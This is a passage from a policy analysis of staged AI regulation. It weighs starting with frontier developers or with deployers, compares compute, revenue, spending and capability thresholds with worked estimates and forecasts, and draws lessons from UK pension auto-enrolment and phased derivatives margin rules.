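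Amodei says that fear of this kind of mistake shaped Anthropic's position. In 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so the company supported transparency laws and did not yet ask for more. He now wants compulsory outside testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. His plan adds stricter duties as evidence comes in, but only for frontier developers.

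Rules for consumer products can go wrong in the same way. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, criticises proposals in Utah and Washington that would make companion chatbots remind users, as often as every hour, that they are talking to an AI. Nobody knows whether the reminders help, and users may learn to ignore them along with more important warnings. Frazier complains that many such state laws do little to collect evidence and have no expiry date. A state could instead try hourly reminders on the two or three largest services first and measure whether they help.

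However, starting small only limits the harm from a standard that is too strict. If a standard is too lax and a dangerous model passes a bad test, the public bears the harm no matter how few companies had to take the test. Lessons from frontier developers may not apply to deployers either. A regulator that spent two years testing whether models can help with nerve agents would learn a lot about running the same test at a smaller developer, but almost nothing about how a hospital should check discharge letters.

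The last of the six claims is that the most capable developers can best afford to comply. Suppose a proper yearly evaluation costs $2 million whatever the size of the company. That is 0.4 percent of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the level at which California's heavier duties begin, but 40 percent for a developer with $5 million. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), written for the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in start-ups, argues that large companies can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance and start-ups can't. Anderljung and colleagues likewise see an advantage in compute thresholds because companies that can pay for a huge training run can usually also pay to comply.

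These numbers are invented, and they leave out a lot:

- The small company's evaluation would probably cost less. If it only had to test what its own fine-tuning had changed, the bill might be $50,000, or 1 percent of its revenue.
- The large company's bill could be higher. Ten evaluations a year would cost it $20 million, or 4 percent.
- Revenue is a poor guide to what a company can afford. A start-up with $5 million in sales may have raised $300 million from investors.
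- The government could pay part of the cost. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller organisations if a licence becomes compulsory.
- An exempt company may still face costs. Frazier notes that start-ups dispute the idea that revenue thresholds spare them. One possible reason is that a large customer may ask every supplier for the documents that the law requires only from the biggest.

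Most importantly, the cost argument leaves out the risk. If the small company's model could help someone create a dangerous pathogen, the damage would be just as great even though the company had only $5 million in revenue. Amodei wants governments to regulate frontier models as they regulate aircraft, and they would not let a small manufacturer skip flight tests even if the tests took up 40 percent of its revenue. Cost is a good reason to exempt small developers whose models are very unlikely to cause grave harm. For other small developers, it is a reason to make the tests cheaper or help pay for them.

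### The case for starting with deployers

The bank's AI system might turn down good applicants from certain neighbourhoods more often than similar applicants from elsewhere. No test for dangerous capabilities would reveal this. The fault might lie in the bank's lending records, its choice of cut-off score, or how much its loan officers trust the ranking. The bank might even be using a simple statistical model that no frontier developer helped build. A country that began with frontier developers could have an excellent safety regime that did nothing to help these applicants.

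Consumer and civil rights groups stress that such harms are already happening. Public Citizen (2025), a consumer advocacy group, told Congress that the harms of AI "are no longer speculative" and listed automated discrimination, workplace surveillance and large-scale fraud among them. Senator Ed Markey's AI Civil Rights Act, described in his speech in the Congressional Record (2025), would set rules for companies that use algorithms to make decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. In July 2026, a group of organisations asked House Democrats for compulsory bias testing in a letter published by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026). They also asked Congress to write "disparate impact" liability into law, which would make companies liable for practices that hurt one group much more than others, even unintentionally.

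Several people in the technology industry would also begin with uses, though for different reasons. One is Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the software company Databricks. His *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026) argues that tests before release can't anticipate every task, tool and setting. A model may later use a tool that didn't exist when the regulator certified the model. Stoica wants continuous independent checks on how AI systems behave in real use, and duties that increase with a system's impact, autonomy and exposure. He would keep testing before release as a baseline, and compares his approach to medicine, where doctors must qualify but also remain accountable for each patient.

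Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2024), worries that if the makers of general-purpose tools were liable, only big companies with large legal teams could build them. He would instead regulate high-risk uses in health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. Newsom (2024) gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047. He wrote that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether it made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

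Supporters of frontier rules accept part of this. Anderljung and colleagues say that whether a model's action is harmful may depend almost entirely on context developers can't see, and that governments should also urgently address the risks of present systems.

#### Does existing law already cover these uses?

People who would regulate uses first disagree about whether deployers need new duties. Perault thinks they mostly don't. Fraud, discrimination and deceptive trading are illegal with or without AI, so he would train prosecutors and help agencies share information before passing new statutes. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* cites HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which predates the widespread use of algorithms in health care but still governs how AI tools handle patients' data. Our hospital would have to follow HIPAA from the first day it used the letter-drafting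 tool.

HIPAA protects the privacy of the patient's records, but it doesn't ensure that the letter gives the right dose. If the dose is wrong, the patient may be able to sue, but only after the harm. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law adds in *AI Civil Rights Act* that people often don't know they were harmed until it is too late. A rejected loan applicant sees one refusal and can't compare it with thousands of other decisions. This is why the Committee supports independent audits as well as a right to sue.

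The Committee's argument is stronger where a harm only shows up in statistics. Perault's approach looks more adequate for fraud or faked intimate images, where the victim usually finds out and the main difficulty is catching the culprit. In both cases, the law may already forbid the conduct, but the conduct is hard to detect. Duties on deployers could help with that.

#### Why not begin there?

Rules about uses can apply too widely. HB 1709, the Texas bill described earlier, defined a "decision" so broadly that it included small steps on the way to a larger one. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a business that advertises a job on social media. The platform's algorithm decides who sees the advert, so the business might have had to write an impact assessment and a risk-management plan just to post it. They think such burdens would discourage companies from trying AI at all.

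Legislators could avoid this with a tighter definition, but they would still have to decide which uses to list. Jeremie Harris told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody can count all the uses of a system like ChatGPT, and that regulating the more extreme risks use by use would be a losing game of "whac-a-mole" (openparliament.ca). In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that once developers have built an unsafe system, a government has no way to enforce restrictions on what people do with it.

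Amodei is more concerned that regulators will slow progress in the applications of AI than that they will miss important risks there. His main example is medicine, where a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the approval process. Anthropic sells its models to companies that build such applications, so he has a commercial reason to hold this view, but slow approval does lead to deaths if the drugs work.

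Harris and Mowshowitz make a strong case that rules for deployers can't replace rules for frontier developers, but they don't show that rules for deployers should come later. The bank's supervisor and a frontier AI agency would employ different people and look for different things, so both could start in the same year. California's legislators seem to take this view. On the first day of their new session in December 2026, they introduced bills on AI that improves itself, independent oversight of frontier developers, and protections for workers and for consumers' data, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

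The order matters more where a legislature can pass only one law. PYMNTS reports that attempts at comprehensive AI regulation in Congress had repeatedly run into political obstacles before the narrower draft appeared in June. Congress may start with frontier developers partly because a bill about a few companies is easier to pass. The order also matters if a frontier law blocks other rules. The Consumer Federation of America opposed the Great American AI Act because it would in many cases prevent states from protecting residents against "the harms they are actually experiencing". That is a strong objection to a frontier law that overrides the states, but it doesn't apply to one that leaves them free to act.

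### The case for binding everyone at once

A third group of arguments supports one rule for all developers, or for all developers and deployers, from the start. Few people seem to want the full set of frontier duties to apply to everyone immediately. HB 1709 came fairly close to applying its own duties to everyone, though it exempted small businesses that only used AI. Some of the best arguments for universal coverage come from people who favor much narrower coverage.

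One objection is that a company's size doesn't determine how dangerous its AI is. A team of six could remove an open-weight model's safeguards and train it on virology papers. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wants to keep the frontier category small, concedes that a threshold can put models with identical capabilities under different rules. A threshold may also burden harmless models and leave out risky ones. Sexton (2026) says in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, written for the think tank Third Way, that good regulation has to manage risks from both frontier and non-frontier AI, in development as well as in use.

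Another argument is that exemptions encourage evasion. A company could divide its research spending among several subsidiaries so that none of them reached the threshold, or stop a training run just short of it. Under a universal rule it would gain nothing from either. A universal rule also needs no second stage. The American laws show that legislators who begin with a few companies may never commit to covering the rest, so anyone who thinks smaller developers need supervision has reason to insist on a universal rule from the start.

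Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has long dealt with companies that split themselves up. Banking and labour regulators, for instance, can treat firms under common control as one. With so few companies at the frontier, an attempt to hide one would also be fairly obvious. This seems right for a large developer with subsidiaries, but it doesn't help with the team of six, which really is small. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to serious risks from AI systems behind the frontier.

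The practical objections to covering every developer are capacity and cost. Forty examiners can't inspect thousands of developers, and a $2 million evaluation would put many small firms out of business even though their models threaten nobody. But both objections apply to making developers prove that their models are safe. A law could forbid every developer to release a model that it knows would substantially help someone build a biological weapon. The developer of a letter-drafting tool would comply without doing anything. The same law could require only frontier developers to test for the danger and show the results to a regulator.

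This division gives advocates of universal coverage much of what they want at little cost. But a small developer that never runs the test may never know that its model is dangerous. A later stage could address this by extending the testing duty to smaller developers whose models might plausibly fail.

### Which claims justify a later stage

A claim supports a staged rollout rather than a permanent tier if it describes a problem that time or effort can solve. The best example is the claim that the standards are untested. Once a regulator has used a test for several years and corrected its faults, there is little reason left to exempt smaller developers from it. A regulator's limited capacity is a similar problem, since it can hire and train more examiners.

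The claim that new dangers appear first at the frontier also supports extending standards to other developers later, because their models can pose the same dangers as they catch up. But it only justifies doing so for smaller developers whose models have reached a dangerous level. A company whose models never come close to that level could stay exempt permanently.

By contrast, the argument from fixed costs supports a permanent tier. A company with $5 million in revenue will find a $2 million evaluation as hard to afford in year six as in year one, unless the evaluation becomes much cheaper or someone else pays. The argument from safeguards in the model also supports a permanent tier, since the better those safeguards work, the less anyone downstream has to do. The small number of frontier developers doesn't favor either design, because even a permanent tier will cover more companies if they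 reach the frontier.

None of the six claims gives a reason to extend standards to the hospital or the bank. The reasons to do so come from people who would start with deployers, who argue that harm depends on context and that some victims can't detect it themselves. Those reasons already apply, and they call for duties adapted to a hospital or a bank. A government that accepts them has little reason to make deployers wait until it has finished with frontier developers.

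## Where should the first line be drawn?

A law that starts with frontier developers needs a test for who they are. Legislators have four main options: how much computing power went into a model, how much money its developer earns, how much the developer spends on research, and what the model can do in tests. The choice determines which companies must comply in the first year. It also affects who must comply later, because some of these measures will cover more companies over time even if nobody amends the law.

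### Training compute

Most frontier laws set their thresholds by training compute, partly because a developer can estimate it before training begins. The usual estimate is based on the number of parameters in the model and the number of training tokens, which are the words and pieces of words the model processes during training.

For each token, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. It then compares the model's prediction with the real next token and works backwards to find out how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic, because the computer must calculate how the error depends on the parameters and also on all the intermediate results. That adds four operations, for a total of six:

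training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes, by this estimate, 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is well above a line at 10^25 but only about a third of 10^26. To cross the higher line, the developer would have to train the model on about 42 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is roughly this size, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

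The formula describes a single successful training run, but real projects also use computing in other ways. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computing it used to generate artificial training data, to restart a run that crashed, or to try a technique that didn't work. They add that training after the main run once took about 1 percent of the total and by 2025 took perhaps 10 to 20 percent. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting everything the developer spends on making the model, so that a company can't leave out steps to stay below a line. But a regulator then has to check the records of the whole project.

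Anyone without those records has to estimate a model's compute. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI infers the figure from the model's test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly put it above a 10^25 line. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4 used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so outsiders can't tell whether it crossed 10^26. A compute line is therefore easy to check only if companies must report their figures honestly and a regulator can inspect the evidence.

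Researchers disagree about whether compute is a useful guide to danger. In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended it as a first filter for picking out general-purpose models that deserve a closer look, according to Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, also from 2024, that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so compute thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk.

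Their positions are partly compatible. If models above the line only have to be tested, the developer of a harmless one spends some time and money on a test, which corrects the mistake. But nobody has to test a dangerous model that falls below the line, so nothing corrects that mistake. Hooker's criticism is therefore much more serious for small, capable models than for large, harmless ones.

### Revenue, research spending and tested capability

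Revenue is the easiest measure to check because accountants already audit it, although a company like Google would have to work out how much of its revenue comes from AI. A revenue threshold covers companies with many customers and the means to comply. It misses a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but hasn't yet sold anything, and it can miss a developer that gives its open-weight models away.

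A line based on research spending would cover both of these if they spend enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that frontier companies change more slowly than their models, so a spending line would need fewer revisions and generalist legislators could follow what was happening. The regulator also wouldn't have to decide when an altered model counts as a new one. But it would have to decide which salaries and computers count as AI research spending, and the line would miss anyone who copies a frontier model cheaply.

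A line based on spending can also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These sums include the cost of serving customers, so they aren't research budgets. A $1 billion line might well have left Anthropic out in 2023, but three years later the company was spending that much about every nine days.

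A threshold based on tested capability comes closest to what legislators care about. It would cover a small model that gives real help with a biological weapon and exclude a huge model that can only translate poetry. But the tests need scarce experts, and testers may miss an ability that a determined user later finds. It is also hard to tell what a model can do while it is still in training.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that capability lines give a developer a reason not to look for danger in its model if finding it is the only thing that would subject the developer to the law. A legislature could avoid most of this problem by using compute or spending to decide who must test, and the test results to decide what else those developers must do. LawAI, a legal research institute, recommended something similar in its comments to a California working group, calling compute an excellent initial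 filter and capability tests a particularly promising complement. A developer might still run the required tests half-heartedly, which is a reason to involve an independent evaluator.

### Four firms under an "and" rule and an "or" rule

Legislators often combine measures, and a single word can then decide who is covered. Suppose a law sets one line at 10^25 FLOP and another at $500 million in yearly revenue. An "and" rule covers firms above both lines, while an "or" rule covers firms above either. Here is how four invented firms would fare:

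| Firm | Largest model it has trained | Yearly revenue | "And" rule | "Or" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | 10^27 FLOP | $20 billion | Covered | Covered |
| New laboratory with a $1.5 billion research budget | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | $20 million | Exempt | Covered |
| Online shoe shop | 10^22 FLOP | $4 billion | Exempt | Covered |
| Start-up that copies a larger model | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | $5 million | Exempt | Exempt |

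The "and" rule exempts the new laboratory, which may be building the most capable model in the country. The "or" rule covers the laboratory, but also the shoe shop, whose model recommends shoes. Counting only revenue from AI would probably exempt the shop, though it might be hard to determine how many of its sales the recommendations caused.

Anthropic's June framework (2026) covers a developer only if it is above 10^25 FLOP and also above either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending. This covers a new laboratory with a large research budget and exempts a shop with a small model. That seems better than requiring developers to meet every threshold or covering those that meet any one.

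None of the three rules covers the start-up. That is the right result if its model can do little harm, but if the model is dangerous, only a capability test or a regulator with the power to name a particular model could make the standards apply to it.

### Is 10^25 FLOP too low?

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, thinks Anthropic's proposed compute line is far too low. When the company's draft bill leaked in October 2026, he asked in a post whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier and warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Leading models now use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed line, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). On 30 November, Sacks argued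 that the costs would fall on smaller developers and help the rich laboratories they compete with.

His figure for the frontier is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning report that the compute used for frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year. Another year of growth at that rate would have taken the largest models past 10^27 FLOP.

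He is also right that a compute threshold alone would be a poor way to exempt start-ups. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and Amodei says it cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which many start-ups can raise. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it couldn't rule out. The 33 came from about a dozen organisations, including the start-ups Inflection and Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

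But Anthropic's proposal has a financial threshold as well as a compute threshold. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would be exempt even if it trained a model at 10^27 FLOP. The leaked bill presumably keeps the financial threshold, since a company spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals" in the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). If so, Sacks's objection is mostly wrong about small companies, and "most of Silicon Valley" is a large exaggeration.

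The word "eventually" gives him a better argument. As computing gets cheaper, almost any serious developer will be able to pass 10^25 FLOP, and the financial conditions will be almost alone in keeping firms out. Anthropic would adjust its revenue threshold for inflation, but the AI industry is growing much faster than prices. Suppose that by 2030 sixty software companies each earn $500 million from AI and have trained a model using that much computing. The framework would cover all sixty, even if only six were near the frontier. A government agency would review the criteria every year, but this would help only if the agency acted on what it found.

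Lowering the line from 10^26 to 10^25 would add a modest number of models today. By CSIS's May 2026 count, the total would have risen from three to about eighteen, before any financial condition excluded some of them. Epoch AI's older list is longer, partly because it includes models whose compute Epoch could only guess at. Even on that list, a regulator would have only a few dozen models to deal with, and far fewer companies.

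Sacks's comparison with the frontier also doesn't show whether the models behind it are safe. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight model in October 2026 had the cyber abilities that the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. If those abilities were dangerous in March, they may still be dangerous in October, unless people have fixed the software they could be used to attack. A law concerned with dangerous cyber abilities therefore can't exempt a model just because a better one has since appeared.

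### A fixed line covers more models every year

Kumar and Manning began their April 2025 forecast with the total computing power that companies would use for AI. They assumed it would grow about fourfold a year, set aside a share for training, and divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. In their median forecasts below, the first three rows give running totals at the end of each year, and the last row counts only that year's new models.

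| Line | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 |
| At least a tenth of the largest model's compute | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

Their 90 percent range for the number of models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028 is wide, from 45 to 148. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published a month later, used a different method and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. It projected more than 200 by 2030.

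The number of known models has so far fallen short of these forecasts. CSIS found three in May 2026, which only matches the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range of 3 to 11 for the end of 2025. The forecasts may have been too high, or developers may have trained such models without saying how much compute they used. Evidence about the computing supply doesn't show which explanation is right. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than Kumar and Manning assumed for AI computing as a whole. But Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and companies like these train the largest models.

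Even if the forecasts are a few years early, a fixed compute threshold will clearly cover more models over time. If a legislature had set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP in 2024, no known model would have been above it. By the end of 2028, the law would cover 81 models on the median forecast, without any vote, review or finding that the extra models were dangerous. The forecasts count models rather than developers, so many of these would come from companies that the law already covered, and others from firms that used to be exempt.

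A fixed compute line therefore extends a standard automatically as the price of computing falls. That is a strange trigger for a staged rollout, because cheaper chips don't show that the first tests worked or that the regulator has hired enough people. The agency with 40 examiners from the earlier example has 8,000 working days a year. It could spend about 470 days on each of the roughly 17 new models above the line in 2026, but only about 235 on each of the 34 in 2028. The line also doesn't extend standards to most deployers, such as our hospital, which could use AI in every ward for decades without training a model of its own.

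Adding a financial condition slows this automatic widening, because the rules then cover only firms that are rich and have trained a large model. Epoch AI concludes that regulators who rely on compute thresholds will have to raise them over time or cope with many models. Kumar and Manning mention that regulators could instead keep the wide coverage but make the duties lighter for less risky models.

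### Why the same number means less each year

Over time, a fixed compute threshold covers more large models, but it can also miss more dangerous small ones, partly because researchers find more efficient training methods. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028 and less than 4 × 10^24 in 2029. A law with a threshold of 10^26 would cover the first developer to reach that ability but miss those who reached it later with less compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the problem could get worse if AI systems start to discover more efficient methods themselves.

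Distillation has a similar effect. Suppose the start-up in the table has a model with 10 billion parameters and trains it on 5 trillion tokens written by the 400-billion-parameter model. The training takes 6 × 10^10 × 5 × 10^12, or 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Running a model takes two forward operations per parameter for each token, so writing the tokens takes another 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Even if the regulator counts both, the total is less than half of 10^25. The start-up would cross that line only if the regulator also counted the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP that somebody else used to train the larger model. The small model may be much worse than the large one in general but still come close to it on the tasks it copies.

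Developers can also make a trained model more capable by giving it more computing power when people use it. OpenAI's o1 works through a problem at length before it answers, and does better on many tasks when it has more time. With our 400-billion-parameter model, a 1,000-token answer takes about 8 × 10^14 operations, or about a hundred times as many if the model first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning. The answer may be far better with the reasoning, but the training compute is 3.6 × 10^25 operations in both cases. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a developer can run hundreds of small models together on one task, and they see no reason to assume that such a system is less dangerous than one large model.

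It makes more sense for a regulator to test a model with as much computing power as a well-funded user could give it than to add the computing from everyday use to its total. A popular model answers billions of harmless questions, so that total would soon pass any line and would reflect the model's popularity more than its abilities.

### Fixed, relative and adjustable lines

The great advantage of a fixed numerical line is that a company can calculate before a training run whether it will be covered, without information about its rivals or a decision from an official. The disadvantage is that legislators have to predict what the number will mean years later, and they have little chance of getting it right.

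A relative line moves with the leading model. In *Data on AI Models*, for instance, Epoch AI calls a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Kumar and Manning consider a line at one-tenth of the largest model's compute. They forecast that this would cover about 15 new models a year throughout the period (last row), which would suit a regulator with a fixed budget. They suggest resetting the line every three months, based on the largest model at the time, so that developers know whether it covers their models.

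A relative line can release a model from the rules without making it any safer. Suppose the line is set at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model. If that model used 10^27 FLOP, the line is at 10^26 and a new model at 3 × 10^26 is covered. Once somebody trains a model at 10^28, the line moves to 10^27, and the next company to release a model at 3 × 10^26 is exempt. Kumar and Manning say that the choice between an absolute and a relative line depends partly on whether risk comes from the amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier. It is hard to see why position would matter much for biological weapons. It might matter more for new dangers, which are most likely to appear in the leading models.

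An adjustable line starts at a fixed number that an agency may change, ideally up or down, as it learns which models are dangerous. LawAI recommends regular reviews, a clause stating the law's purpose, and a body with the information and expertise to update the line. Anthropic wants safeguards against giving the agency too much discretion. These requests are reasonable because a company that starts a six-month training run needs to know that the line won't move halfway through.

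An adjustable line depends more on the quality of the agency than the other lines do. If the agency is slow, the line is fixed in practice, and without good tests the agency can't judge where to move it. The proposals so far offer little guidance. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's blueprint is far more specific about overriding state laws than about how to define thresholds or measure what they are based on.

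The best available choice for a first stage is probably a compute threshold near 10^25 FLOP combined with Anthropic's revenue or spending condition. An agency would be able to raise or lower both thresholds if it published its reasons. The low compute threshold allows for more efficient training methods, and the financial condition exempts most start-ups. The agency would also need the power to add any model that a test has shown to be dangerous, however small the model or its developer. Without that power, the start-up with the distilled model would be exempt until it met the financial condition.

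## What happened where regulators started with the largest firms and carried the rollout through?

A staged rollout works only if the later groups also join, and in several fields outside AI they have. Between 2012 and 2018, the United Kingdom extended a pension duty from its largest employers to its smallest. International regulators phased in derivatives rules in a similar way between 2016 and 2022, and from 2010 to 2018 the European Union extended its rules from chemicals sold in very large amounts to those sold by the tonne. In American aviation, a safety rule that began with airlines will reach charter operators in May 2027. These cases are good evidence of how a regulator can reach the last stage and what that costs, but not of how often such plans succeed, since other staged rollouts have stopped partway.

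### Workplace pensions in the United Kingdom

In April 2012, only 36 percent of private-sector employees in the UK were saving in a workplace pension, down from 48 percent in 1997. The government responded with automatic enrolment, which requires employers to put eligible workers into a pension and pay into it unless they opt out. Workers are eligible if they are between 22 and state pension age and earn more than £10,000 a year. Cribb and Emmerson (2021) explain in *What Can We Learn about Automatic Enrollment into Pensions from Small Employers?* that every employer had the same duty and only the start dates differed.

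The very largest employers began automatic enrolment in October 2012, and medium-sized employers had joined by June 2015. Small and micro employers followed between June 2015 and May 2017, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Automatic enrolment qualitative research with newborn employers*. Firms that first hired someone during the rollout had until February 2018 to start. Since October 2017, the duty has applied to new employers as soon as they take on their first worker.

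This order gave small employers and pension companies time to prepare, and it still reached most workers early. The National Audit Office's *Automatic enrolment to workplace pensions* (2015) reports that 58,000 employers had complied by late 2015, and that large and medium-sized employers had about 75 percent of all eligible workers. Those 58,000 were roughly 4 percent of the 1.4 million or so employers that had complied by the end of 2018.

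When the Department for Work and Pensions studied 50 large employers that joined in the first few months, participation had risen from 61 to 83 percent, and only 9 percent of the workers they enrolled had opted out.

The best evidence on small employers comes from how the government happened to set their start dates. For firms with fewer than 30 staff, the date depended on the last two digits of the employer's payroll tax code. The tax authority issues these codes in sequence, and the last two digits change about sixty times a day, so they have nothing to do with how a firm treats its staff. In April 2016, some small employers had passed their start date and others had not, only because of those digits.

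Cribb and Emmerson found that 70 percent of eligible workers were saving in a workplace pension where the duty had begun, against 23 percent where it had not. After adjusting for differences in pay, age, industry and other characteristics, they estimated that the duty raised participation by 44 percentage points. The first group contained only 291 workers, but the estimate is about sixteen times its standard error, too large to be due to chance. Their earlier study of medium and large employers had found a rise of 37 percentage points.

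The duty raised pension participation more at small employers, which had started from a much lower base. But participation there settled at about 70 percent, compared with around 90 percent at the largest firms. Differences in pay, age, job tenure and industry explain none of that gap. Cribb and Emmerson suggest several possible reasons, including that small firms may explain pensions less well, ignore the duty, or illegally offer staff slightly higher pay to opt out. They can't tell which matters most.

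Small firms were also more likely to overlook the paperwork. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Automatic Enrolment evaluation report 2018* cites a 2017 survey in which 91 percent of large employers knew they had to declare their compliance to the regulator, compared with 60 percent of employers with fewer than five staff, though many of the smallest had not yet reached their start date. The Pensions Regulator sent nearly 61,000 compliance notices in the year to March 2018, up from nearly 34,000 the year before, and most of the employers complied once reminded. Those that didn't faced fines starting at £400.

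The government also made sure that small employers could find a pension provider. In 2010 it set up a pension scheme called NEST, which must accept any employer that wants to use it, even a café with three staff that might not interest a commercial pension company. By March 2018 more than 616,000 employers had joined.

The median employer had spent £500 on setting up automatic enrolment by August 2015, according to CIPP's *Automatic Enrolment*. That figure excludes contributions and mostly predates the rollout to small firms. Only 1 percent of employers whose contribution costs rose responded by cutting what they offered existing members.

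Staging the rollout also reduced pension saving for workers at small firms. Cribb and Emmerson estimate that automatic enrolment raised average contributions at small employers by about £45 a month for each eligible worker. A worker whose employer joined in April 2016, three and a half years after the largest firms, would therefore have missed about £1,900 of pension saving on average, some of which would have come out of their own pay.

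The main change in the duty, a higher minimum contribution, came after the last employers had joined. Until April 2018, total contributions only had to reach 2 percent of a band of the worker's earnings. The minimum then rose to 5 percent, and a year later to 8 percent. Opt-outs did not increase after the first rise. American frontier AI law has so far added duties, such as Illinois's audits, for the same few companies instead of first extending the existing duties to others.

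### Margin rules for derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Many derivatives pass through a clearing house, which stands between the two sides and pays if one of them fails. With the rest, each firm relies on the other to pay. After the 2008 financial crisis, the international standard-setters for banks (the Basel Committee) and securities markets (IOSCO) decided that firms trading these uncleared derivatives should exchange "initial margin", which is collateral that each side can draw on if the other defaults.

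Regulators brought firms under the margin rules by size, measured by the total face value of a corporate group's uncleared derivatives. The Basel Committee and IOSCO's *Review of the implementation of margin requirements for non-centrally cleared derivatives* (2025) sets out the final timetable, in which the threshold fell from €3 trillion to €8 billion over six years. The United States used the same numbers in dollars. Haynes, Lau and Tuckman's *Initial Margin Phase 5* (2018) estimated how many firms would join at each step and how much of the market they held. All three were economists at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US derivatives regulator.

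| Start | Threshold | New firms in the US data | Share of all covered derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 to September 2018, in three steps | 3 trillion, falling to 1.5 trillion | 23 | 83% |
| September 2019 | 750 billion | 20 | 6% |
| September 2021 | 50 billion | about 160 | 8% |
| September 2022 | 8 billion | about 540 | 3% |

The last two rows were originally a single phase. After four fairly small steps, the threshold was to drop from 750 billion to 8 billion in September 2020. Haynes and colleagues found that this would bring in 704 firms at once, compared with 43 in all the earlier phases combined. The 704 firms held only 11 percent of the derivatives but would need nearly 7,000 new margin arrangements with dealers, each with its own legal documents. The industry expected the phase to cover about 1,100 firms and 9,500 trading relationships worldwide.

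Some of that work would have been pointless. Certain currency contracts counted towards the threshold even though nobody had to post margin on them, so a firm that traded little else would have had to prepare for margin payments it would never make. Without those contracts, 203 of the 704 firms would have fallen below 8 billion.

In March 2019, ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, asked regulators to raise the threshold for the final phase of the margin rules, which would have permanently exempted many of the smaller firms (ISDA, 2019). The regulators kept the threshold and changed the timetable. In July they split the phase in two, so that firms above €50 billion would still join in September 2020 while the rest had until September 2021 (Markets Media). When Covid-19 arrived, they moved both dates back by another year (Markets Media, *Industry Welcomes Delay to Final Phase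 of Margin Rules*). They had already delayed the whole schedule by nine months in 2015 (National Law Review, *Global Regulators Push Back Margin Requirements for Non-Cleared Derivatives*, 2015). The smallest firms still joined, almost three years later than first planned.

Splitting the final phase in two looks sensible in hindsight. In a 2024 survey of 76 banks, the last two phases covered 2,040 and 2,780 trading relationships, compared with 2,178 for the first four phases combined. Without the split, more than two-thirds of the relationships would have come under the rules on the same day.

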